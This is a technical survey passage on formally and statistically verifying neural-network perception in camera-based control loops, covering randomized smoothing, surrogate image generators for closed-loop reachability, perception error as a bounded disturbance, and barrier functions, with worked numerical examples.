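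Engineers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues list one such network that sorts photos into ten classes. Trained for ε = 2/255, it classifies 83.5% of test images correctly and is proven robust on 66.0%. A network of the same design trained for ε = 8/255 classifies 57.2% correctly and is proven robust on 35.5%.

A proof can also be wrong because the program that produced it has bugs, even if the underlying method is sound. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, 58 for nnenum, and one for the winner. The organisers can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the transformer problems, a tool called ACT claimed proofs for all 200, 77 more than the winner. It received no penalty there, but this is weak evidence that the claims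 are true, because problems with easily found counterexamples had already been removed. Many verification algorithms also assume exact arithmetic, whereas the network runs with rounded numbers. Vibecheck, which came second, had no recorded errors. An AI coding assistant wrote most of it, directed by two researchers over two months. A long-term aim of the competition is to require proofs that a separate program can check, which would make it less important who or what wrote the verifier.

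### Boxes and keypoints

Object detectors return boxes, and the usual measure of agreement between two boxes is intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the area they cover together. IoU is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap.

Once a verifier has bounds on the edges of the predicted box, it can bound the IoU. In the horizontal direction alone, suppose the true box runs from 0 to 100 pixels and the predicted box starts at 0 and ends somewhere between 90 and 110. The intersection is then between 90 and 100 pixels long, and the union between 100 and 110. Dividing the smallest intersection by the largest union gives 90/110, or 0.82, which is too low because no single box produces both. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) derives separate formulas for a predicted box that is too short and one that is too long. Here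 the formulas give 90/100 and 100/110, so the true minimum is 0.90. In *Verification for Object Detection* (2024), Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA built a verifier for the IoU that outperformed a plain interval version on runway images and handwritten digits.

A bounding box with a good IoU can still lead to harm. If a car estimates distance from the height of the box, a box that is 10% too short makes a vehicle 25 m away appear almost 28 m away.

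The 2026 competition included an object detector, a version of YOLOv2 with a much smaller core and images of 52 × 52 pixels. The property requires that, under any bounded change to the pixels, at least one box still predicts the same object with sufficient confidence. α,β-CROWN proved this in 66 of 72 cases (92%). As its designers describe it, the property does not limit how far the box may move. *LipSSD* (2026) also mentions a runway detector that Nirala and Sarkar trained and certified with interval bounds on crops of 128 × 128 pixels, but describes formal verification as not yet applicable to large detectors and datasets.

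Keypoint detectors locate specific points on a known object, such as the corners of a runway. A geometric calculation then uses these points to find the object's pose (its position and orientation). In *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods*, Hutchison and Liu (2024) work backwards from the tolerable pose error to calculate how far each keypoint may move. They then phrase the result as a classification problem that existing verifiers can handle.

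A separate limit for each keypoint is stricter than necessary, because errors in several points can partly cancel in the pose. *From Decoupled to Coupled* therefore verifies the points jointly. The perturbations are local occlusions, in which something covers part of the scene. At the loosest error tolerance, the joint method verified 199 of 200 images and the baseline verified 95. At a tighter tolerance the joint method verified 136 of 190, and at the tightest it verified only 10 of 97. The baseline verified none at either of these two tolerances. Ordinary testing passed 86 of the last 97 images, so for most of them it is unknown whether the network is robust. It may well be, but the over-approximation is too coarse to prove it.

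### Randomized smoothing

For networks beyond the reach of these tools there is a statistical alternative that never looks inside the network. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to the image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and returns the most frequent answer. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every pixel. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) writes the smoothed classifier g, built from any classifier f, as

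g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + noise) = c) is largest

Suppose the network answers "obstacle" on noisy copies of an image with probability p. If the image changes a little, the new cloud of noisy copies overlaps heavily with the old one, so p cannot drop far. In the worst case, the images that f calls "obstacle" end at a flat boundary at right angles to the change. For a change of size r this gives

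new probability ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal random number is below t. The bound depends only on p, r and σ, whatever the architecture of the network, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out. "Obstacle" remains the majority answer as long as the right-hand side exceeds one half, which means r < σ Φ⁻¹(p). *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that certified robustness does not yet imply security, gives the general form with the two most likely classes:

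r = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here p₁ is a lower bound on the probability of the most likely class, and p₂ is an upper bound on the probability of the second most likely class. Both are estimated from a finite number of noisy copies of the input, so the certificate holds only with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%.

With p = 0.99, σ = 0.25 and pixel values from 0 to 1, r is 0.58. This is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes. If the change is spread evenly over the 128 pixels of the small taxiing image, each pixel can change by about 13 brightness steps out of 255. If it is spread evenly over the 216,000 numbers of a TaxiNet image, each number can change by a third of a step.

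The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, so the vehicle has to run that classifier on every frame. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that this usually takes tens of thousands of passes through the network per image. The braking car makes twenty decisions a second, so even at 10,000 passes per image it would need 200,000 passes a second. Smoothing often also requires training on noisy images, which can lower accuracy on clean ones. Lin and colleagues propose a method that replaces most of the sampling with a calculation on probabilities. It reduces the computation per image by nearly a factor of ten, and by a factor of up to 494 on two small computers of the kind found in robots.

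Median smoothing applies the same idea to numbers by taking the median of each box coordinate over the noisy copies. *LipSSD* describes it as a way to certify both the coordinates and the classes of boxes. If the image changes by r = σ, the new median lies between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the old values.

Verification of semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel as a class such as road, car or pedestrian, relies most on statistical methods. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) finds that formal methods either fail to scale to networks for high-resolution images or give bounds too loose to be useful. Smoothing takes a vote at each pixel and abstains where the vote is too close. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) compares smoothing with another statistical technique, conformal inference (see "Error bounds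 learned from calibration data"), on HRNetV2, a large network for street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. Conformal inference left significantly fewer pixels without a certificate at the same perturbation radii, averaged over 200 test images. The two guarantees are defined differently, however, so fewer uncertified pixels do not by themselves mean a stronger result. Verification took 210 seconds, during which the braking car would make 4,200 decisions, so it is too slow to run while driving.

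### From a robust network to a safe vehicle

Suppose a verifier has proved for 10,000 test images of a taxiway that no change of up to 2/255 per pixel noticeably alters the estimate. This would show that the aircraft is safe only if the set of images covered around each test image included the changes that occur on a real taxiway, and it includes hardly any of them. If the centre line has brightness 230 and the asphalt 80, shifting the line by one pixel changes the pixels along its edge by 150 steps, 75 times the permitted amount. A shadow or a wet patch has a similar effect. The set consists mostly of images with faint noise that no camera would produce. Even a competition benchmark for camera movement covers shifts of only about a hundredth of a millimetre.

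The conclusion also requires the network's output on the test image to be correct. Robustness is defined relative to that output, so a network can be provably robust around an image it misclassifies. Excluding such images requires labels, as in certified accuracy, which counts only images that are both correctly classified and provably robust.

Finally, the aircraft will see images that are not in the test set. At twenty images a second, it will see 72,000 in an hour, and it would be surprising if any matched a test image to within two brightness steps in every pixel. One can instead run the check on each new image during operation, as a guard (see "Markov models built from measured error rates"), but one still doesn't know whether the network has read that image correctly. In *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, guidance for developers of autonomous vehicles, Khlaaf and Ryan raise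 similar objections and conclude that it is unclear what assurance, if any, such an analysis provides.

A proof about the network alone is useful when the perturbation set matches a real fault. For example, a camera pixel may be stuck at an unknown value. If the verifier lets that pixel take any value and keeps the others fixed, a proof covers the fault completely for that image. An occlusion of known size and position can be treated the same way. Such a proof rules out one specific cause of a wrong estimate, which an engineer can state exactly.

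Network verification can also be a step in a larger proof. Three of the approaches to whole-loop verification that Mitra and colleagues survey use it. One of the competition's benchmarks, for example, connects an image generator, the taxiing network of Katz and colleagues, and the controller in sequence. The combined network has four inputs: the offset, the heading error and two numbers that represent variation in the surroundings. The property requires the steering command to stay between two linear functions of the state. A tool for vehicle dynamics can then use these bounds in place of the network. α,β-CROWN proved the property in 59 of the 60 cases and found a counterexample in the other. The proofs cover whole regions of aircraft positions rather than individual test images, but they hold only for images that the generator produces.

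## Modelling the camera to verify the whole loop

The image generator in that competition benchmark fills the gap left by h, the one function in the loop for which nobody has an equation. Researchers call such a stand-in a surrogate. It computes an image g(s, z) from the state s and a few numbers z, known as latents, which account for whatever else can change the picture. With g in place of h, the loop becomes

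s′ = f(s, c(p(g(s, z))))

and a verifier can bound every function on the right-hand side. The pixels are now intermediate values, like the outputs of a hidden layer, and the only inputs left to split are the state variables and the latents, four numbers in the taxiing benchmark instead of 128.

If Z is the set of latents that the proof takes into account, the proof extends to the real vehicle as long as

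h(s, Ξ) ⊆ g(s, Z) for every state s

For each state s, the surrogate must be able to generate every image the camera can take in that state. If it misses one, the proof may not hold for the real system, because that image could be the one that causes a crash. Extra images only make the property harder to prove. The surrogates below differ in how closely they meet this condition and in how hard they are to bound.

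### Cameras written as geometry

For a pinhole camera, the textbook model of a lens, the formula is short. A point x metres to the side and r metres ahead appears F·x/r pixels from the centre of the image, where F is the focal length in pixels. With F = 100, the edge of a white line 2 m to the side and 20 m ahead appears in column 10. The area to the left of an edge in column u covers the share

ReLU(u − k) − ReLU(u − k − 1)

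of the pixel between columns k and k + 1. This is 0 if u is below k, 1 if u is above k + 1, and u − k in between. The brightness of the pixel follows from a formula of the same kind as a network layer.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry used pinhole geometry in NNLander-VeriF, a tool for aircraft that land by camera. As Mitra and colleagues describe it, the tool rewrites the camera model as a neural network, attaches it to the network that flies the aircraft, and passes the combination to an ordinary network verifier. The camera model includes the runway's dimensions, so engineers have to rebuild it for each runway. It also leaves out light and weather, and a given position always yields the same image.

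Habeeb, Deka and colleagues use the fact that a digital image changes in jumps. If the camera in the example records only whole columns, the edge stays in column 10 while x is anywhere between 2 m and 2.2 m. An image-invariant region is a set of camera positions that all yield exactly the same image. The network needs to run only once per region, and its output there is a single known value, so no bounds are needed. The difficulty is that there can be as many regions as different images the camera can produce. The scenes consist of triangles, and Mitra and colleagues report that the largest ones, with up to 800 triangle edges, took about an hour. A follow-up method that represents many images at once scales substantially better.

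### Learning the camera from recorded images

Geometric models require someone to describe the scene. Katz and colleagues avoid this by training a generative adversarial network (GAN) on images of the runway. In a GAN, a generator produces images from a few input numbers, and a second network learns to tell these images from real ones. The two networks are trained against each other, and only the generator is needed afterwards. Katz (2023) describes three steps in *Safe Machine Learning-Based Perception via Closed-Loop Analysis*: training the generator, connecting it to the control network, and checking how well it reproduces the real images.

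The first version of the taxiing generator had 2.76 million parameters, so Katz and colleagues trained a smaller network with 232,000 parameters to imitate it. They then divided the states into 128 × 128 cells and bounded the steering command in each. They used these bounds to compute whether the aircraft can ever leave the runway and whether the controller keeps it near the centre line.

The generator's two latents have no physical meaning. During training, they came to encode whatever helped the generator produce varied pictures, so a proof for all values between −0.8 and 0.8 doesn't correspond to any particular range of daylight or wear on the markings.

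### Scenes assembled from parts

Simulated scenes often consist of a few rigid objects in front of a background. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, cut such a scene into its objects and let the state move each one separately. Every object has a mask α, which gives the share of each pixel that the object covers. With one object, the brightness of a pixel is

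α · object + (1 − α) · background

and further objects go on top in the same way. Suppose a dark pole has brightness 50 and the background 200. If the pole's angle is known only to within a degree or so, the pole may cover between 20% and 60% of some pixel, whose brightness is then between 110 and 170. An existing tool bounds each mask by linear functions of the angle. The verifier then bounds the blended image, the controller's action and the next state.

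Estornell and colleagues tested this on three standard control tasks with colour images of up to 100 × 100 pixels. At the largest size, bounding the images for a single time step took 4 seconds for a pendulum and 26 seconds for Acrobot, a two-link arm. The reachable sets remained useful for several steps, but they became looser with every step and, in general, with larger images. Different image sizes used different controllers, so the looseness may partly come from how those controllers behave. The method requires a scene that splits into objects with simple movements, and Estornell and colleagues consider it best suited to simulation.

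Most real scenes don't come with masks, but one can learn a three-dimensional model from photographs, such as a neural radiance field (NeRF), and render it from any viewpoint. Abstract rendering bounds every pixel of such a rendering over a range of camera positions. The bounds hold for the learned scene, but they may not contain the real images if the reconstruction is inaccurate. Estornell and colleagues caution that learned image models may not give true over-approximations. Mitra and colleagues mention a controller that uses a NeRF to predict its next image, whose designers left bounds on the reconstruction error to future work.

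### World models, with and without latents

A world model is a network that learns to generate what a sensor would observe. *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems* (Geng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a world model with no latents, which generates exactly one image for each state. Geng and colleagues argue that a GAN's latents exist to create variety, whereas verification requires knowing precisely which images belong to a state. For one narrow range of pendulum positions, a GAN with two latents between −0.1 and 0.1 gave much wider pixel ranges than the world model, and the pendulum spread into what should have been background.

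During training they minimise the sum of two errors:

loss = weighted pixel error + λ · (action on generated image − action on real image)²

The second term penalises the surrogate for errors that change what the controller does. On CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole, the term reduced a bound on how far surrogate runs stray from runs with the original images. The bound fell from 0.111 to 0.093, compared with 1.472 for the GAN. Because the term involves the controller, the surrogate would have to be retrained for a new one. The model also cannot represent a change in the light.

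Akinwande and colleagues bring the latents back but give them a physical meaning. In their colour version of the braking benchmark, z is the height of the sun above the horizon, between 0° and 90°. The distance first passes through layers that build up an image from 4 × 4 to 32 × 32 pixels. The sun's height then acts on whole channels (layers of the image, such as the red one):

new value = (1 + γ(z)) · old value + β(z)

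where γ and β are linear in z. The sun can therefore make a channel brighter or increase its contrast but can't easily move the obstacle. The model has 28,591 parameters and trains in about 30 seconds on frames from simulated drives. The GAN that Cai and colleagues had published for the same task has 3.86 million.

The sun stays fixed during the training drives, but the proof allows z to take any value at every step. The proof must therefore cover impossible jumps in the sun's position, so the verifier may fail to prove that some starting states are safe even though they are safe under any real sun.

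### Why errors grow from step to step

Any of these surrogates lets a verifier compute bounds on the next state. A trip consists of hundreds of steps, though, and small overestimates compound. Take a vehicle whose offset y is between −1 and 1 m and whose controller halves the offset at each step:

y′ = y + u, with u = −0.5y

After one step the offset is between −0.5 and 0.5 m. If a tool bounds u first, it gets a range of −0.5 to 0.5, and adding this to the range of y gives −1.5 to 1.5 m. This is too wide because bounding u separately discards the fact that u is negative whenever y is positive. After ten steps the true range is ±1 mm, while the computed one is ±58 m. Cai and colleagues therefore join the dynamics to the surrogate and the controller and bound all of them together, so that y − 0.5y simplifies to 0.5y before the bounds are computed.

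Joining the functions within a step doesn't stop the computed set of states from growing too large between steps. A vehicle that weaves around its centre line alternates between being off to one side and pointing the wrong way, which is roughly a rotation in the plane of offset and heading. If each step rotates this plane by 45°, a square of states with sides of 2 becomes a diamond, and the smallest upright square around the diamond has sides of 2.8. Starting the next step from that square and enclosing the result in the same way gives a square with sides of 4, although the true set is again a square with sides of 2. The computed set doubles in width every two steps. To avoid this, Cai and colleagues unroll the loop by writing several steps as one large network and bounding the final state directly in terms of the initial state. The larger network is harder to bound, which limits how many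 steps can be unrolled.

Geng and colleagues represent the states with star sets instead of boxes. A star set has a centre and a few direction vectors, with linear limits on how far the set extends along each. Rotating a star set turns its vectors without introducing error, and every weighted sum in a network is also exact, so only the nonlinear functions introduce error.

In a revised version of their study, Geng and colleagues measured where the excess comes from on four benchmarks, using linear bounds. On average, the surrogate and the image-based controller caused between 67% and 78% of it, and the equations of motion caused the rest. Their share was between 36% and 62% for starting sets 1% as wide as the full range, because the images barely vary within such a set, and at least 83% for sets 10% as wide. The procedures that follow therefore begin by cutting the starting states into small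 cells.

### From a cell to a verdict

Akinwande and colleagues combine most of these ideas in one procedure. On the braking benchmark it works as follows.

1. Divide the starting states into a grid of 100 × 100 cells, each 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s.
2. Try to falsify the cell. A program simulates 5,000 random starts with random latents. If the car hits the obstacle in one of them and a more precise calculation confirms it, the whole cell counts as unsafe, even if most starts in it are safe.
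3. Otherwise, bound forward. From the ranges of distance and speed, the verifier bounds the image, then the estimate, the braking command and the next state, for up to 238 steps (11.9 seconds). The cell is proved safe if the upper bound on the speed reaches zero while the lower bound on the distance is still positive.
4. If the bounds are too loose, refine. The verifier tunes the slopes of its linear bounds and cuts the cell into up to 6 × 6 smaller ones, all of which have to pass.
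5. Unroll several steps and bound them together.
6. Work backward from the unsafe set.

Working backward, the verifier computes a set containing every state from which the car could still hit the obstacle in the remaining time. If the forward set at some intermediate step does not overlap with this set, the cell is safe, and the forward bounds don't have to stay tight until the final step. Suppose the forward bounds guarantee at some step that the car is at least 8 m away and moving no faster than 5 m/s. In this benchmark the car slows at 2.53 m/s² even if the controller commands no braking, so it stops within about 5 m and cannot hit the obstacle, whatever the later images look like.

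### The 10,000 cells of the braking benchmark

| Surrogate | Verified by | Safe | Falsified | Open | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grey images | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, grey images | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| World model, colour images | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The first two rows concern the same surrogate, so the comparison is fair, except that Cai and colleagues don't specify their hardware. Akinwande and colleagues spent about 1,030 of their 1,043 GPU-hours on the cells that the earlier method had left open. Forward bounds proved 2,208 of the 6,536 safe cells, refinement 551, backward analysis 3,774 and unrolling three. Akinwande and colleagues don't yet know why unrolling contributes so little.

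In the colour version, 1,825 cells were still unresolved, and the procedure had not yet reached 1,822 of them. On grey images, the first 80% of cells took 160 GPU-hours and the last 20% took 880. If colour images follow the same pattern, finishing the grid for this loop, which has two state variables, will take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

These counts make perception look more important than it is. In many cells, the verdict follows from the weakest and strongest possible braking alone (2.53 and 7.93 m/s²). In about 3,770 cells, the car stops in time whatever the network returns. About 3,310 others contain starting states from which even full braking comes too late. The images can affect the verdict only in the remaining 2,900 or so.

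Backward analysis proved 3,774 cells on the grey benchmark, so close to 3,770 that they are probably the same cells. If so, none of the earlier proofs depended on the network's estimates, because the 3,774 include all 2,669 cells that Cai and colleagues had verified. The new procedure proved about 2,760 cells where the estimates do matter, which is a bigger advance than the totals suggest. The colour result looks weaker by the same calculation, because the open cells are 18% of the grid but may be more than 60% of the cells in which the images matter.

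The images in this benchmark are 32 × 32 pixels, or 1,024 numbers in grey and 3,072 in colour. A TaxiNet image has 70 times as many numbers as the colour version. The grey surrogate's images also hardly vary, because each of its four latents is limited to between −0.01 and 0.01. If the latents followed a standard normal distribution in training, as is usual for GANs, that range covers less than 1% of each latent's values. The complete result for grey images is therefore close to a proof for one fixed picture per distance.

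### The price of attention

Cai and colleagues published the colour benchmark with a perception network that contains attention layers, the building block of transformers. For the colour result, Akinwande and colleagues replaced this network with a convolutional one, which computes weighted sums over small patches of the image.

An attention layer multiplies numbers computed from the image by weights that it also computes from the image. Such products are hard to bound. For example, if a is between 0 and 1 and b = 1 − a, then a·b is never more than 0.25. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1, and the standard linear bounds (a·b ≤ a and a·b ≤ b) reduce this only to 0.5. One attention layer contains many such products, and it also divides by a sum that depends on the image.

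To measure the computation required, Akinwande and colleagues gave three networks 10 GPU-hours each on the colour world model, starting from the same block of cells.

| Perception network | Parameters | Cells proved | Mean error in distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.38 m |
| Attention, small | 112,000 | 55 | 0.38 m |
| Attention, as published | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.17 m |

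Of two networks with about the same size and accuracy, the one with attention yields half as many proofs. The published network took about an hour per cell, twelve times as long as the convolutional one. It is also more than twice as accurate, so an engineer who wants a proof today has a reason to choose the less accurate convolutional network. Cai and colleagues' GAN for colour images also contains attention, and the resulting verification problem did not fit into the memory of an H100, one of the larger GPUs for AI.

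### What the proof says about the real camera

All 10,000 verdicts apply to a car whose camera has been replaced by the surrogate. To extend them to a real car, someone would have to show that the surrogate can generate every image the real camera can take, and nobody has. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that they measure fidelity empirically and that no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces. Their reference images are also simulated, so extending the verdicts to the road would require a second step, from simulator to reality.

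The measured gaps are large. On held-out frames, the colour world model has a root-mean-square error of 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 30 brightness steps out of 255. The grey GAN, the surrogate used in the only complete result, has an error of 47 steps. Robustness proofs already struggle when every pixel may deviate by one or two steps, far less than they would have to allow to cover these errors. The GAN may be somewhat better than it appears from this comparison, because its training data is unpublished and may show different scenes, and because the colour world model, unlike the GANs, receives the sun's height for each test frame.

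A large pixel error may not matter if the network still returns the same estimate. Akinwande and colleagues therefore also compare the network's distance estimates on real and generated frames, and Geng and colleagues train their surrogate to preserve the controller's actions. Both are better targets than pixel brightness, but both methods check only a finite number of frames, and a proof should cover every possible frame.

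The oldest reply to the objection is the recall metric of Katz and colleagues. For each recorded image oᵢ they search for the most similar image that the generator can draw, and they count how often the two are close enough:

recall(δ) = share of recorded images oᵢ with a generated image at distance δ or less

This tests the right direction of the condition, since missing images are the dangerous ones. For a taxiing image with 128 pixels between 0 and 1, a distance of 1 means a typical pixel is off by about 23 brightness steps. Katz and colleagues used the metric to show that one generator was better than another, but it can't show that a generator is good enough. They computed it on training images, so it doesn't account for conditions nobody photographed, such as a wet runway.

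Physical latents address a different part of the objection. If z is the sun's height, one can state which conditions the proof is meant to cover and compare them with the operational design domain. Those conditions don't include rain, a dirty lens or a different car as the obstacle, and the frames all come from one simulated town. Even with a physically meaningful latent, the surrogate may render a low sun inaccurately, and the proof would still succeed for all heights from 0° to 90°.

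Another reply is that failures found in world models have turned out to be real. Akinwande and colleagues cite such a result for two-armed robots. This is a good reason to take the falsified cells seriously, and an engineer can check each one by replaying the run in the full simulator. But it is much weaker evidence that the cells proved safe really are safe, because a surrogate can reproduce many real failures and still miss others.

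Only Geng and colleagues quantify the model error and use it in the proof. They run the loop from random starting states, once with the original images and once with the surrogate, and record the largest distance between the two runs. They use conformal prediction, a statistical method (see "Error bounds learned from calibration data"), to compute a margin that this distance exceeds in a new run with a probability of at most 5%. They widen the final reachable set by the margin. If the wider set still lies within the goal, the original system reaches the goal with a probability of at least 95%, provided that its starting state comes from the same distribution. This guarantee is weaker than a proof for every starting state, because the up to 5% of starting states it doesn't cover may all lie in the same region of the state space.

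The margin can also greatly reduce how much the method certifies. On MountainCar, where a car has to get up a hill, the method certified 96% of the cells in which all test runs succeeded, and adding the margin lowered this to 94%. The share fell from 93% to 65% on the pendulum and from 85% to 13% on CartPole. The pole on the cart may lean by at most 12°, and the margin of 0.093 radians takes up more than 5° of that on either side. The "real" camera in these experiments was the simulator's renderer, with a plain background and constant light. In the revised version of the study, Geng and colleagues certify only the surrogate loop and describe the transfer to the real system as future work.

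## Perception error as a disturbance in a dynamical system

Control engineers avoid the problem of matching a surrogate to the real camera by leaving images out of the model altogether. They assume only that the estimate is off by at most some amount ε, and then work out what the loop does with such an error. Camera and network together reduce to one line:

ŝ = s + e, with |e| ≤ ε

Perception error is treated here as the bounded state error from the list of substitutes for correctness. Its bound ε is measured in metres or degrees rather than pixel brightness. The error e may take any value within the bound at every step, as if an opponent chose it. To the controller, it is then equivalent to a gust of wind or any other outside influence, which engineers call a disturbance. Control theory has well-understood methods for bounded disturbances.

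### Stability, disturbances and invariant sets

Let x be a deviation that should be zero, such as the offset from the centre line. A loop without disturbances is stable if a vehicle that starts near zero stays near zero, and asymptotically stable if it also returns there. A common way to prove this is to find numbers A and λ, with λ below 1, such that

|xₜ| ≤ A λᵗ |x₀|

With A = 1 and λ = 0.5, an initial offset of 4 m shrinks to at most 12.5 cm in five steps.

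A vehicle in constant wind never returns exactly to zero. Input-to-state stability requires instead that the remaining deviation be limited by the size of the disturbance:

|xₜ| ≤ A λᵗ |x₀| + G · (largest disturbance so far)

The number G is the gain from disturbance to state. (The general definition allows increasing functions in place of the multiplications.)

A set C of states is invariant if the loop cannot leave it:

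x in C implies x′ in C, for every permitted disturbance

If C contains all starting states and no unsafe ones, the vehicle stays safe at every later step. A proof about one step therefore covers a trip of any length, whereas the braking benchmark needed bounds for up to 238 consecutive steps.

### A worked bound

Suppose a vehicle has offset x, the network returns x + e, the controller moves the vehicle back by a fraction k of that estimate, and wind adds w:

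x′ = x − k(x + e) + w

with |e| ≤ ε, |w| ≤ W and 0 < k ≤ 1. Collecting the terms in x gives x′ = (1 − k)x − ke + w, so

|x′| ≤ (1 − k)|x| + kε + W

The right-hand side equals |x| when |x| = ε + W/k. An offset larger than this value must shrink, and a smaller one cannot grow past it. With k = 0.5, ε = 0.4 m and W = 0.1 m, the vehicle settles within 0.6 m of the centre line. From a start at 4 m, the successive bounds are 2.3 m, 1.45 m and 1.03 m. The interval from −0.6 to 0.6 m is invariant because 0.5 · 0.6 + 0.5 · 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.6. The bound is exact because the vehicle comes to rest 0.6 m off the line if e is always −0.4 m and the wind always pushes by 0.1 m.

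Stronger steering reduces the part of the bound that comes from the wind. The bound is 1.4 m at k = 0.1 and 0.5 m at k = 1. The bound never falls below ε, because the controller steers towards the place where the estimate is zero.

A real aircraft has to turn before it can move sideways, so its gain from error to offset can exceed 1. Engineers can calculate this gain when the equations of motion are linear. For nonlinear equations, *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) treats the perception error as an input that an adversary controls over time, and checks whether the system stays safe up to a fixed final time under the worst input.

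### When the error grows with the offset

So far ε has been the same everywhere. Suppose instead that the network gets worse as the vehicle leaves the centre line:

|e| ≤ ε + γ|x|

The same calculation now gives

|x′| ≤ (1 − k(1 − γ))|x| + kε + W

and the offset settles within (ε + W/k)/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.5 this is 1.2 m, twice the earlier bound, and at γ = 0.9 it is 6 m. Once γ reaches 1, no bound follows. A network that returns zero for every image shows why. Its error is e = −x, which satisfies the condition with ε = 0 and γ = 1. The controller never steers, and a wind of 0.1 m per step carries the vehicle 8 m off the line in 80 steps. With γ above 1 the estimate can even have the wrong sign. If the vehicle is at 2 m and the estimate is −1 m, the controller moves it out to 2.5 m.

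This matters for networks trained mostly near the centre line, where competent drivers and pilots produce most of the recordings. Such a network can achieve a low average error by returning values close to zero, even for the few images taken far from the line. Its ε is then small and its γ close to 1. A test set from the same recordings mostly measures ε, so the network appears accurate until a gust pushes the vehicle to where training images were sparse. There the error is larger, the correction is weaker, and the next image may come from even further out.

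The formula for the error must also hold wherever the vehicle can go. If engineers have checked it only up to 1 m, the bound of 1.2 m is not guaranteed, because a vehicle at 1 m could be at 1.05 m a step later, where the formula has not been checked. If they have checked it up to 1.2 m or more, a vehicle that starts within the checked range stays in it.

### Staying close to the training data

Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, turn this reasoning into a design procedure. They assume known linear equations of motion and a camera that always produces the same image in the same state, so that the error is a function e(x) of the state. At a training state x_d the error is known. Around it, they assume that the error changes at a limited rate S:

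|e(x)| ≤ |e(x_d)| + S |x − x_d|, as long as |x − x_d| ≤ r

If the error at a training state is 0.4 m and S is 0.5, the error 1 m away is at most 0.9 m.

S is unknown in advance, so one estimates it by collecting more images on a fine grid around each training state, taking the steepest change in error, and adding a margin because the error may change more steeply between grid points. The number of grid points depends on the number of state variables, not the number of pixels. With ten points per direction, two variables need 100 images around each training state and six variables need a million. The margin depends on how smooth the error function is, which one has to assume.

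The other half of the procedure is a controller that keeps the vehicle where this bound is valid. Dean and colleagues use system level synthesis, a method that writes the state as a weighted sum of all past disturbances and perception errors. The designer chooses the weights directly, subject to linear equations which ensure that some controller produces them. The gain G from perception error to state is then a quantity the designer can limit. Let D be the largest distance from the training data if perception were perfect, and R the largest error on the training data. The vehicle stays within

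(D + G R) / (1 − G S)

of the training data, provided that G S is below 1 and the result is no larger than r. In the worked example, the only training state is the centre line, D is W/k = 0.2 m, R is 0.4 m, G is 1 and S is γ. At γ = 0.5 the formula gives the same 1.2 m.

A controller with a small G reacts less to its sensor and therefore follows its route less closely, so D grows. The designer has to balance a small G against a small D, and there may be no solution if the route leads far from the training data. Dean and colleagues show that for some systems no proof can relax the condition on GS, because some error function with slope S destroys stability as soon as G reaches 1/S. The network that always returns zero is an example.

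Experiments with the method used 800 × 600 pixel dashboard images from CARLA, a driving simulator, and simplified equations of motion. One perception component was a convolutional network trained on about 30,000 images. Another matched visual features against some 200 reference images from known positions. Over 200 runs each, the robust controllers kept the simulated car near the training data. Standard controllers, designed as if the perception estimate were an ordinary noisy signal, let the car drift away from the data until perception failed.

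### Calculating ε from the network

Dean and colleagues measure perception error, whereas *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proposes calculating it with network verification. A reachability tool then treats the verifier's bound on the network's output as a disturbance.

They demonstrate perception and control on separate examples. The network reads a handwritten digit and returns a number near 0 for even digits and near 1 for odd ones. For pixel changes of up to 0.01, the verifier bounded the change in output by about 0.1 on average over 100 images and by 0.29 in the worst case. The control example is an electric motor whose speed and current must both stay between −0.5 and 0.5. Starting from an estimate of 0.45 for both, the tool proved one controller safe for estimation errors of up to 0.05 but not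 for errors of 0.1 or more. It also failed to prove one of four controllers safe at an error of 0.05. All four are asymptotically stable, but a stable loop may exceed its limits before it settles.

The motor tolerates 0.05, and the network bound averages 0.1. The two examples use unrelated scales, but these numbers suggest how hard it would be to join them. Wang and colleagues also assume that the network is exactly right on the unperturbed image, so one would have to add its error on ordinary images to the calculated bound. They describe bounding that error as very challenging in general.

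### Barrier functions

Engineers often want to keep an existing controller and intervene only when it is about to do something dangerous. A control barrier function makes this possible. It is a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge, and the condition limits how fast it may fall:

ḣ ≥ −α h

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is a positive constant (or, more generally, an increasing function). The closer the vehicle is to the edge, the more slowly it may approach, and on the edge h must not decrease. The safe set is therefore invariant. A safety filter solves a small optimisation problem at every moment to pick, among all actions that satisfy the condition, the one closest to the ordinary controller's output.

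A robot driving towards a wall at speed u must stay at least 2 m away from it. If d is the distance to the wall, h = d − 2 and α = 0.5 per second, the condition becomes u ≤ 0.5(d − 2). At an estimated distance of 10 m, the robot may drive at up to 4 m/s. If the estimate may be 1 m too large, the filter must subtract 1 m from it, which lowers the limit to 3.5 m/s.

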